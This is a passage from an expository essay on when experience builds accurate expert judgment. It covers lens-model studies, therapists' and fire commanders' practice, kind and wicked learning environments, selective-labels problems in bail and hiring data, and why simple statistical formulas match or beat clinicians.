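The rows overlap because some experiments combined several kinds of feedback. They are also hard to compare directly because groups that started lower had more room to improve. After adjusting for starting levels and features of the task, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information added about 0.1 to the gain in the product of matching and consistency, but they could not detect a benefit in accuracy. They found no benefit from outcome feedback on either measure.

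That last result is weaker than it seems. Only ten environments had no feedback, so the analysis mostly compares outcome feedback with other kinds. It also compares different experiments, not people randomly assigned to see outcomes or not. The improvement without any feedback could mean that practice alone makes people more consistent, but ten environments are too few to establish this. The analysis suggests that seeing outcomes is a poor substitute for learning how the task works, but not that outcomes are useless.

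### Why the laboratory and the field might differ

Outcome feedback in these experiments was almost immediate, so delay cannot explain why it helped so little. The training may have been too short. A hundred trials are enough to notice a strong cue but not a weak one, and Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice. In one of Karelaia and Hogarth's regressions, each additional 100 trials was associated with a 0.06 increase in accuracy, but their other regressions did not confirm the effect.

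Noise in the feedback probably matters more. In a dissertation that Holzworth summarizes, Howson (1977) gave everyone complete instructions for a task, then varied the feedback. People who saw noisy outcomes did worse than people who got no feedback. People who got "calculated" feedback, presumably the answer the rule gives without chance variation, did better than both. A learner can read the exact outcome on the back of a card and still be unsure of the rule, which is what they need to learn. Kahneman and Klein's word "unequivocal" therefore has to apply to what the outcome shows about the rule as well as to the outcome itself.

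Noise is only part of the explanation, because Adelman (1981) found that outcome feedback could lag behind fuller feedback even when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly. In that experiment, with 60 students, fuller feedback produced better results when the task description gave no hint of how the cues worked, but outcome feedback did just as well when the description gave a true hint. This fits Brehmer's view that people test rules they already have in mind. A nurse who knows what infection does to a newborn's circulation starts with a roughly correct idea and only needs outcomes to refine it. Prior knowledge can also mislead. In Adelman's earlier dissertation, people whose task suggested the wrong relationships did as badly with fuller feedback as with outcomes alone, unless the experimenter took steps to motivate them.

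Cues outside the laboratory also tend to overlap. A sick infant may be pale, sleepy and bloated at once, so a nurse who has learned any of these signs already has much of the information in the others. Karelaia and Hogarth found that practice made the largest difference where cues overlapped most. With highly redundant cues, the product of matching and consistency averaged 0.46 in studies without learning trials and 0.83 in studies with them. With unrelated cues, the figures were 0.72 and 0.73. Only 25 environments had highly redundant cues, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, it suggests that learning from experience is unusually hard in the standard experiment, which uses a few unrelated cues.

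People at work can often investigate as well. Lindberg and Brehmer (1977) let students choose which combinations of cues to see outcomes for. This helped the students find the right rules, but they still applied them inconsistently. A fire commander does something similar by directing water at one spot and watching what changes.

Seeing outcomes quickly can be enough to build skill when the cues are strong or overlapping and the learner already has a fairly good idea of what to look for. Without these advantages, more experience may add little.

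### Therapists over the years

Psychotherapy allows a much longer test. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, followed 170 therapists at a university counseling center for an average of 4.7 years. Before every session, their 6,591 patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily functioning. The therapists could see the scores in real time and use them as they liked. The center assigned patients mainly according to which therapist had a free appointment, which makes it less likely that experienced therapists received harder cases.

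Patients improved by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as in clinical trials. But with each additional year of a therapist's experience, the improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations, or roughly one fewer successful outcome in every 148 patients. The decline is tiny, but its 95% confidence interval (0.004 to 0.021 a year) excludes an average gain. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the severity of patients' problems, the length of treatment and the therapist's age. Experienced therapists did have slightly fewer patients drop out in the first two sessions. Results trended upward for 39% of the therapists, but half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer, so many of those trends could be chance.

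These therapists had prompt feedback in clear numbers, but they had no way to trace a patient's progress to anything in particular they had done. Differences between therapists accounted for only about 1% of the variation in improvement, a correlation of 0.1. By the rule of thumb above, a therapist would need about 400 patients to notice a technique with an effect of that size, and the busiest therapist in the study had 360. The study measured how patients fared, not how accurately therapists judged them, so some therapists may have become better judges without getting better results.

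*Does practice really make perfect?* (Germer, Weyrich and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study in *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* and largely found no association between experience and outcome. FORRT lists it as a successful replication.

Purposeful practice may improve therapists' results more than experience alone. *The role of deliberate practice* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) examined 17 therapists with 1,632 clients. Years of experience did not predict the clients' outcomes, but the time therapists spent working on their skills did. With only 17 therapists, the result could easily reflect some other difference between them, such as motivation. Miller, who also worked on the counseling-center study, describes an agency that built such practice into the job and where more than 150 clinicians improved slowly but steadily over seven years. Miller promotes this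 kind of training, and other changes at the agency may have contributed to the improvement. *A systematic review of deliberate practice in psychotherapy* (2025) describes the supporting evidence as emerging and complicated by confusion over what counts as deliberate practice.

### Does a fire commander get enough practice?

Firefighting is one of Kahneman and Klein's main examples of a job that builds real intuition. Krasuski (2015), in *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground*, doubts that commanders have enough opportunity to learn. The most experienced commander in Warsaw had spent a total of 1,256 hours in command, or about 31 forty-hour weeks, with feedback of only middling quality. Krasuski, who proposes computer systems to support or even replace commanders, holds that skilled intuition requires tens of thousands of hours with high-quality feedback.

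Kahneman and Klein give the figure of 10,000 hours for chess masters and add that most skills take less. Hours are also an awkward measure of practice, because people learn from events. The officers in Klein's fireground interviews described about five decision points per incident. If the Warsaw commander's incidents lasted an hour on average and involved as many decision points, 1,256 hours would include around 6,000. That estimate is probably too high, because Klein and his colleagues had picked difficult incidents, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed the practice in a laboratory experiment. The total also leaves out the fires a commander attended under someone else's command.

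The mix of fires in those hours matters more than the total. A commander may see hundreds of ordinary house fires but never a large industrial one. Kahneman and Klein say that firefighters had no opportunity to learn how a skyscraper burns when the heat shielding of its structure is unexpectedly damaged. The condition therefore seems to be met for common fires but not for rare ones. The Warsaw figure measures only exposure, so it cannot show how good the commander's intuition was in either case.

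### Imagined fires, stories and training

Fire commanders get practice from imagined fires as well as real ones. Kahneman and Klein suggest that an experienced commander, through years of thinking and talking about the work, has "probably imagined many more" fires than he or she has attended.

An imagined fire behaves as the commander believes fires behave, so imagination alone cannot correct a mistaken belief. Imagination can help someone rehearse a response or notice a gap in a plan, as when the commander at the overpass pictured the rescue harness and saw the danger.

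A colleague's story can add something new because a real fire determined how it ended. An officer who describes the hot, quiet house whose floor collapsed gives listeners both the warning signs and their cause, which is close to task information. But firefighters are less likely to tell stories about hot, quiet houses where nothing happened, so listeners may learn that a sign matters without learning how often it is a false alarm.

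Formal training can pass on cues more systematically. Kahneman and Klein report that the program for teaching new nurses the early signs of sepsis has spread widely, but give no figures on whether nurses who took it recognized infections sooner. The closest experimental evidence comes from simpler tasks. Andersson and Brehmer (1978) found that people learned a nonlinear relationship much better from someone who already knew it than from outcomes alone. For a linear relationship, a teacher made very little difference. In an earlier experiment with 40 high school students, they also found that an untrained partner made learning worse when the students' roles were unclear. Stories and scenarios should therefore help most with patterns that are hard to discover from experience, provided the teacher has the pattern right.

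## Misleading feedback and expertise used outside its range

The medical writer Lewis Thomas described a physician in a New York hospital, early in the twentieth century, who had a reputation for recognizing typhoid fever in its first stages. The physician believed he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, and he used this method to predict who would fall ill. His predictions always came true because he did not wash his hands and was carrying typhoid from one patient to the next.

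The physician had plenty of practice and soon got a clear result for each prediction. But the results could not show whether tongues reveal typhoid, because his examination caused the illness it was meant to detect. To find out, he would have had to make some predictions without touching the patient. The story is only an anecdote, but faster or clearer feedback would not have solved the problem it describes.

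The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* (2002), he calls an environment kind if people get accurate and timely feedback on their judgments, and wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading. In a wicked environment, people can learn to trust quite inaccurate judgments. Often their own actions distort the feedback. Someone who smiles at an acquaintance and gets a smile back may conclude that the acquaintance likes them, but the acquaintance might not have smiled unprompted.

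Kahneman and Klein argue that experienced people will find any simple, valid cue, except in wicked environments. Experts who keep failing in a wicked environment may therefore be missing cues that exist.

### The learning setting and the setting of use

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, define the distinction more precisely. People learn something in one setting and apply it in another. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from chance differences, and wicked if it does not. In their example, a personnel manager has seen how past applicants' test scores related to their later performance, and now uses the test to choose among new applicants. They describe six ways the two settings can be related.

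| Relation between the settings | In the hiring example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | Scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match except for chance differences | Scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| The learning setting lacks some cases found in the setting of use | The firm never hired anyone who scored below 10, so the manager has not seen how such people perform | Wicked |
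| The setting of use lacks some cases found in the learning setting | The local university has lowered its admission standards and high scorers no longer apply, but the manager does not know this | Wicked |
| They overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | New employees get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which raises their performance | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | The manager judges applicants by their looks, which are unrelated to performance | Wicked |

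Experience in a kind environment gives a true picture of the cues, however good or bad they are, so a kind environment can still be unpredictable. Even a fair coin is kind by this definition, since past tosses resemble future ones and people correctly learn from them that nothing predicts the outcome. The requirement of valid cues therefore still applies in a kind environment.

Wicked environments also differ in how much they harm judgment. If the best applicants stop applying, the old relationship between scores and performance may still hold. The manager can then judge each applicant as well as before, but will expect too many good ones. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be worse in a kind environment that is very noisy than in a wicked one with missing cases. This seems to conflict with their claim that accurate judgment requires a kind environment. It seems safer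 to say that a judge in a wicked environment may be accurate, but cannot tell from experience alone whether they are.

More experience reduces errors caused by chance, but it doesn't correct misleading feedback. If 60% of a group of employees do well, a manager who watches 100 of them could easily see a success rate between 50% and 70%. With 10,000 employees, the range narrows to between 59% and 61%. But if the firm gives them all excellent mentors who raise their success rate to 80%, the manager who watches 10,000 will see a rate very close to 80%. The larger sample will make that rate look better supported, but a manager who relies on it will overestimate how well employees do without a mentor.

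Experience can prepare people for some changes over time. Someone who has lived through several winters can predict the next one, because experience has taught them the pattern. Problems arise when conditions differ in ways that people have no reason to suspect. According to Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, many errors arise because people assume without thinking that the setting where they learned matches the one where they apply what they learned. This assumption is simple and often good enough. Even people who know that their experience leaves out some cases may not know how to correct for them.

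### A worthless test that seems to work

Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth had analyzed the hiring problem in 1978, in a formal model of how people come to trust poor judgment. They summarized the argument in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). People assess their judgments by the outcomes of acting on them, but someone who rejects an applicant usually never learns how that applicant would have done. The outcomes people do see depend on the share of applicants who would succeed anyway, how many the firm selects, and how it treats the people it selects.

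To see how these factors combine, suppose 60% of 1,000 applicants would succeed in the job without special help. The manager hires the 100 with the highest scores on a test that does not predict job performance, so the people hired are no better than the rest. Mentoring then raises their success rate to 80%.

| Group | Would succeed without mentoring | Would fail without mentoring | What the manager sees |
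|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hired | 60 | 40 | 80 successes and 20 failures |
| 900 rejected | 540 | 360 | Nothing |

To the manager, the test appears to work four times out of five. But 60 of the 80 successes come from the general quality of the applicants and 20 from the mentors, so choosing applicants at random would have produced the same result. The manager never sees the evidence against the test, which is that 540 rejected applicants would also have succeeded, even without a mentor.

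A useful test could produce almost the same record. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a test that correlates 0.3 with performance would give about 79 successes in 100 hires without mentoring. The manager cannot use the success rate alone to tell which of the two situations is real.

The manager could instead check whether the highest scorers among those hired do better than the others. This test is fair if everyone gets the same mentoring, but it is slow. People in the top tenth have fairly similar scores, so a correlation of 0.3 among all applicants shrinks to about 0.13 among those hired. The manager would need about 240 hires to detect it, by the 4/r² rule of thumb.

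For the same reason, selection can make a valid cue look useless. An airline that accepts only pilots with excellent eyesight may find no relation between eyesight and safety among its pilots, but it would be wrong to conclude that eyesight doesn't matter.

Mistaken rejections are harder to correct than mistaken acceptances. A manager who hires the wrong person will probably find out, but one who gives up a new process after a bad result that was due to chance will never see the good results that might have followed. Hogarth and colleagues include this problem, known as the "hot stove" effect, among their examples of wicked learning. They also note that failed businesses disappear from view, which makes starting a business look safer than it is.

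People can sometimes escape misleading feedback by running an experiment, but they may have to accept worse results while they do it. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service and they tip more, which seems to confirm his belief. He could test it by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. If his judgment is sound, the experiment will lose him money, so he might reasonably choose to keep his good income without finding out why he has it.

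Occasionally an outside event provides the missing cases. Dana, Dawes and Peterson describe one in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*. In 1979, Texas legislators required a medical school in Houston to admit 50 applicants it had already rejected. Unstructured interviews had played a large part in the school's original decisions. The new law let the school see how rejected applicants did as students, which its usual records could never show. From their own experiments, Dana and colleagues conclude that an interviewer's impressions can feel valid even when the interview is useless.

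### Outcomes missing from the data

The same gap appears when researchers use records of past decisions to train or test a statistical formula. In many American courts, a judge decides whether a defendant can go free until trial. The records can show whether released defendants missed their court date or committed another crime, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a formula learns to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) faced it when they compared judges' release decisions with an algorithm's predictions.

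*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains the consequence in terms of probabilities. The goal is to estimate P(Y=1|X), the probability of an outcome Y for a person with recorded characteristics X. A formula trained only on the people whom the decision-makers selected instead estimates P(Y=1|X, D=1), where D=1 means the person was selected.

The difference can be large when judges use information that is not in the records. Imagine 100 young defendants with one previous conviction each. Half have relatives in court to support them. If released, 10% of this half would reoffend, compared with 40% of the other half. The judge notices the relatives and releases only the 50 defendants whose relatives came. The records do not include this detail, so they show only that 10% of the released young defendants with one conviction reoffended. A court that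 relied on the formula's 10% estimate and released all such defendants would see 25% of them reoffend, two and a half times as many as it expected.

In this example, the judge's decision hides outcomes but does not change anyone's behavior. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes this from what it calls intervention effects, where the decision changes the outcome itself. In the hiring example, the outcomes of the 900 rejected applicants are hidden, and mentoring is an intervention. The two problems need different corrections. Following up the rejected applicants in similar jobs elsewhere would reveal some of the hidden outcomes, but would not show how much of the hired group's success came from mentoring.

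Outcomes are missing in this way wherever people screen cases. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from research on medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit, financial auditing and social media moderation. For instance, a hospital learns laboratory test results only for the patients a doctor decided to test.

### Partial remedies

One remedy relies on differences between decision-makers. Suppose cases reach two judges more or less at random, and one releases 90 of every 100 defendants while the other releases 70. Researchers can use an algorithm to remove the 20 it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are known because the lenient judge released them. If 7 of these 70 reoffend, compared with 10 of the 70 whom the stricter judge released, the algorithm has chosen better than the stricter judge. According to *Learning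 with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), Lakkaraju and colleagues used this method, called contraction, to show that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. The method cannot test how well the algorithm assesses the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges would not seem less accurate just for being more lenient. 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The judges may well have had information that the algorithm lacked, but most did not use it to improve their decisions. Their situation was also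 wicked in Hogarth's sense, because a judge who overrides a recommendation to release someone never learns whether the recommendation was right.

A randomized trial can measure some differences exactly even though many outcomes stay hidden. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses a loan example to explain a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to loan officers who work alone and another 1,000 to officers who get advice from an AI system. Each group of officers approves 700 loans. Without the advice, 610 borrowers repay and 90 default; with it, 630 repay and 70 default.

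Because the lender assigned applicants at random, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay a loan. The officers with advice approved 20 more of these people, so they must have turned away about 20 fewer, although nobody knows how many of them each group turned away. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the advice prevented about 40 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. This assumes that a borrower's chance of repaying does not depend on how the officer decided or on who else gets a loan.

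The trial cannot show exactly how well the AI system would do on its own. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, the system would approve 100 whom the officers rejected. If all 100 would repay, the system avoids 100 of the officers' mistakes, and if all would default, it makes 100 new ones. Without further assumptions, the difference between the system's and the officers' number of mistakes can only be narrowed to a range 200 wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to narrow this range further by combining the outcomes from both groups of officers, but they cannot eliminate the uncertainty.

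Researchers can also fill the gaps with expert opinion. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes that when experts consistently reject a type of case, the formula should treat their shared prediction as the outcome. This is sensible if the experts agree because they are right. But if every manager in an industry used the same worthless test, they would all reject the 900 applicants, and the formula would record 540 likely successes as failures. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method of this type in simulations that varied the bias the experts shared. The method did better than the alternatives in every case but one, which the paper describes as its failure mode.

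The most direct solution is to accept some cases that the decision-maker would normally reject, and see what happens. A lender can budget for the losses as the price of information. In court, the experiment may lead to a crime against someone who never agreed to it, or to jail for a defendant who was not dangerous. Such experiments are therefore easiest to justify where a wrong decision does little harm, which is also where learning the truth matters least.

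### Skill in one task and not in another

Hidden outcomes help explain why the same professional can be skilled at one task and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. They give the example of auditors, who may be good at judging "hard" data such as accounts receivable (the money customers owe a company) but much worse at judging signs of fraud.

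Their source for the auditor example is a personal communication from Shanteau, so it is more an informed opinion than a measurement. But the difference is plausible, because customers eventually pay or fail to pay, so the auditor can learn which debts were doubtful. A fraud that the auditor misses may never come to light, and the auditor will then remember the company as honest. Even a long career might include few frauds that the auditor could learn from.

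Financial analysts have a different problem. They may judge companies well, but they cannot tell which shares are underpriced, because share prices leave them almost no valid cues to learn. Better feedback might help the auditor detect fraud, but it could mainly teach the analyst to stop predicting which shares are underpriced.

Kahneman and Klein write that psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on their short-term judgments about a patient or a conflict, but not on their long-term forecasts. Skill can also vary with what is being predicted. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and precipitation more successfully than hail.

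Kahneman and Klein had different cases in mind. Klein thought of experts who do their usual task in an unfamiliar situation, such as a physician whose patient fits no known category. Good physicians often notice that something is odd, as the fire officer did in the hot, quiet house, and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Kahneman thought of experts who use familiar knowledge for a new purpose, such as an analyst who moves from judging a company's prospects to judging its share price. The company, accounts and managers are the same as before, so nothing looks odd and the analyst's ability to notice anomalies doesn't help.

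Some professionals seem to know where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein report that, in Klein's experience, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgments outside their field, but they give no count of how often this happens. They suggest that standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes teach people these limits. People without these advantages may feel just as sure of themselves outside their field as within it, and their clients can find it equally hard to tell where the expertise ends.

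### Simulated experience

When people learn the wrong lesson from a wicked environment, one response is to build a kind one. In 2011, Hogarth and Emre Soyer gave people probability problems that most people get wrong. Participants could watch the outcomes of a simulated process one after another instead of relying on a description. Hogarth and colleagues report that participants' judgments became quite accurate and that they were confident in their answers.

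Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a screening test detects 8 of them but also gives a false alarm for 99 of the 990 healthy people. Someone who reads these figures may think a positive result almost certainly means illness. A simulation could show people who tested positive one at a time and reveal whether each is ill. After a few dozen people, it would be obvious that most are healthy. Of the 107 people who test positive, 8 are ill, or about 7%, and the viewer can get close to this proportion without a formula.

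Whoever builds the simulation needs at least a good model of the process. A simulation of the screening test, for example, needs the true rates of disease and false alarms. If the builder took the disease rate from the patients whom doctors had chosen to test, the simulation would repeat the error in the records, and more practice would only make the wrong answer more familiar.

Simulation can still help when some facts are missing. The hiring manager does not know how the rejected applicants would have done, but could simulate a firm that hires at random and gives everyone a mentor. Seeing about 80 of every 100 hires succeed, year after year, might persuade the manager that the test's record proves very little. To learn whether the test is any good, the manager would still need outcomes for people with low scores.

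Auditors could practice in a similar way on accounts where a trainer has planted frauds. They would learn immediately which ones they missed, which they seldom find out in their ordinary work. But the trainer can plant only the kinds of fraud that someone has already uncovered, and would have to make them about as rare as real ones, or the auditors would learn to suspect fraud too often.

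## Why simple formulas match or beat clinicians

Clinical psychologists learn under several of these difficulties at once. Their cues are weak, they often never find out what happened to former patients, and treatment changes the outcomes they are trying to predict. Tversky and Kahneman built their skepticism on Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies. These studies compared predictions made by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of a statistical formula, for outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

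### A fair contest

Meehl was asking how well people combine information once they have it. Grove and Meehl describe two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the data into a prediction. Both methods can use the same data, including an interviewer's impressions. For example, a psychologist's rating of how anxious a patient seems can go into the equation along with the test scores.

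In a fair comparison, the clinician and the formula predict the same outcome for the same people, and the formula is tested on cases that weren't used to fit it. Ideally, both also have the same information. In many of Meehl's studies the clinicians had more, which makes the formulas' success more striking. But a comparison can also favor the formula, because a clinician who normally talks to patients may do badly when given only a sheet of scores.

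Which method looks better can also depend on how researchers count mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A doctor sends 400 patients for further tests and finds 95 of the 100, while a formula sends 250 and finds 90. The doctor misses fewer cases but sends 305 healthy people for tests, compared with 160 for the formula. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) concludes that differences of this kind in medicine probably come from different thresholds for calling a result positive. Which method is better then depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm. Correlations avoid this problem because they measure how well a judge ranks the cases, regardless of the cutoff.

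### The later reviews

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behavior. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Some of their largest advantages were in predicting college grades, throat infections, suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of psychiatric hospital stays.

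A later meta-analysis covered 67 studies from 56 years of research and looked only at mental health practitioners. It also favored the formulas, by 13% in its most stringent selection of studies. The two reviews probably share many studies, so the second is only partly independent of the first. The advantage varied with what was being predicted, the type of formula and how much information the clinicians had.

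Meehl's result has therefore held up, but it is often overstated. Clinicians tied with the formulas in almost half of the 136 studies. A tie still matters to a hospital, because a formula costs much less than a psychologist's time. But it doesn't show that the psychologists lacked skill.

### A formula fitted to the clinician

Most of these formulas need a record of past outcomes, which may not exist. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested a way to improve clinicians' predictions without one. (This is Lewis Goldberg, not the Goldberg who studied therapists' experience.)

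Meehl had collected results from a personality test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, for 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis, which involves losing touch with reality, or neurosis, an older term for conditions such as severe anxiety that do not. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the 11 test scores for each patient and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. According to the lore of the test, the important thing was the pattern of the scores, so a weighted sum should have worked badly.

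Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' diagnoses, so each formula only imitated one psychologist. He then compared the psychologists and their formulas with the diagnoses.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
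| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

The model was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of 29 cases. The average gain was only 0.03, and the largest was 0.07. When Goldberg fitted the models to half the patients and tested them on the other half, they were still more accurate than the psychologists 86% of the time. Models fitted to only a tenth of the patients were more accurate on the rest 72% of the time.

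The result is weaker in the three of seven patient groups that Goldberg marks as uncontaminated, which presumably means that the people who made the diagnoses had not relied on the test. In the two smaller of these three, the typical model beat the typical psychologist by 0.02 and 0.10, but in the largest it lost by 0.07. Weighted by the number of patients, the psychologists come out slightly ahead. However, Wiggins and Kohen also found the effect in 1971, when they asked 80 psychology students to predict other students' grades from ten measures. All 80 models did better than the people they imitated.

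### How a copy can beat the original

A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two occasions, while the model always gives the same rating to the same scores. The model therefore removes much of the random variation in the psychologist's judgments, but it keeps any mistake the psychologist makes regularly, such as giving one scale twice the weight it deserves.

The lens model equation shows how much each of these matters. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, matching (G) was 0.68, predictability (Re) 0.46, consistency (Rs) 0.77 and unmodeled knowledge (C) 0.08. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so Rs becomes 1 and the second term of the equation disappears. This leaves an accuracy of G·Re, and the model's advantage over the judge is:

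G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The first part is the gain from consistency, 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.07. The second is the loss of whatever the psychologist knew that can't be written as a weighted sum, about 0.05. The difference is close to the 0.03 that Goldberg observed. Perfect weights would help much more, raising G to 1 and accuracy from 0.31 to 0.46, but finding them requires data on the diagnoses.

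Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removed random variation and worked slightly better than the typical model (0.35 against 0.31). Fitting a model to the average did not improve the result further. Averaging keeps some of the knowledge that a weighted sum leaves out, but it requires 29 people to rate every patient.

Across the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, models of judges had an average accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges. The models' advantage was larger when the judges had little expertise, when researchers gave the judges the cue values, and when the cues overlapped little. The 0.64 comes from multiplying G by Re, not from testing the models on new cases, so the true advantage may be smaller. Kaufmann and colleagues found that correcting for measurement flaws makes the models' advantage look larger. Their corrected averages imply an accuracy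 of about 0.62 for the models and 0.45 for the judges.

### Crude weights

Goldberg thought that his models worked because they captured a psychologist's sound strategy and removed the noise. If so, the psychologist's weights should work better than weights chosen some other way. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reports testing this with Bernard Corrigan. They put all the cues on a common scale and built 10,000 formulas with random weights for each prediction task. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that higher test scores, for instance, always counted in a student's favor. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

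| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
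| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better than both in every task. The judges who predicted the professors' ratings were an admissions committee, and their result is based on only 23 students, but the pattern holds without that row.

Crude weights work because changing the weights often changes the ranking very little. If one formula counts the first of two unrelated cues twice as much as the second, and another formula does the reverse, their predictions still have a correlation of 0.8, or higher if the cues overlap. Equal weights also can't fit accidents in the data. Dawes estimates that researchers need 15 to 20 cases per cue before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal ones.

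These results suggest that the psychologists' weights reflected little expertise beyond knowing whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. According to Dawes, people's real skill is knowing what to look for. He and Corrigan concluded that once someone has chosen the right cues, all that remains is to add them up. The study of Hodgkin's disease fits this view. The pathologists' overall ratings of severity did not predict survival, but a formula that combined the features they had coded on the slides did. The pathologists had therefore noticed useful information but failed to combine it well.

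### Weak cues and lapses of attention

Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that people are simply bad at judgment. They argue that formulas clearly outperform people under two quite different conditions. One is low validity, where people struggle to detect weak cues and use them consistently. Their example is personal loans. Few borrowers default, so it is hard to learn what distinguishes those who do, and lenders have largely replaced loan officers' judgment with formulas. Kahneman and Klein report that decisions became faster, cheaper and fairer.

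The other condition is very high validity. An airport train operator knows exactly when to brake, and no formula could improve on that knowledge. But someone who does this thousands of times will occasionally stop paying attention. Even one braking error in 10,000 is a good reason to automate the train.

Between these extremes, people are more likely to match a formula. This explanation fits the many ties in the reviews, but Kahneman and Klein did not sort the 136 studies by validity to test it. The Hodgkin's study also counts somewhat against their claim that formulas have not revealed highly valid cues that clinicians missed, though Dawes does not say how strongly the coded features predicted survival.

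### When a formula is practical

Naturalistic researchers such as Klein stress that a formula is hard to build and use properly. Kahneman and Klein list five requirements:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- an outcome that people can measure reliably
- a body of similar cases
- enough benefit to justify the cost
- a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete

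The fire commander at the overpass could not have met the third requirement, because few people have ever hung from a highway sign. A clinic predicting which patients will recover may not meet the second until it defines recovery. Goldberg's and Dawes's methods relax both requirements, because neither a model of the judge nor an equal-weight formula needs past outcomes. But without outcomes, nobody can check how accurate the formula is or notice when it stops working.

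Kahneman and Klein agree that people must continue to supervise any formula that replaces human judgment and watch for relevant changes in the environment. They warn that this is difficult because operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions, an effect called automation bias.

A formula can also miss a rare fact that decides the case. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts, with 90% probability, that a certain professor will go to the movies on Friday. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. No formula includes broken legs, because they are too rare to appear in the data, but any sensible person can see at once that they matter.

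But clinicians can mistake ordinary cases for broken-leg cases. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 75 right, and a clinician reverses 20 of them. If the formula was as accurate on those 20 as on the rest, the clinician turns 15 correct predictions into mistakes and corrects only 5, leaving 65 right. Overriding helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician picks. The bail judges in the earlier study mostly failed to pick cases where the formula was wrong. Clinicians can also notice a formula's errors while missing their own, more numerous ones. Dawes tells of a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who had done better.

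### Gigerenzer's defense of simple rules

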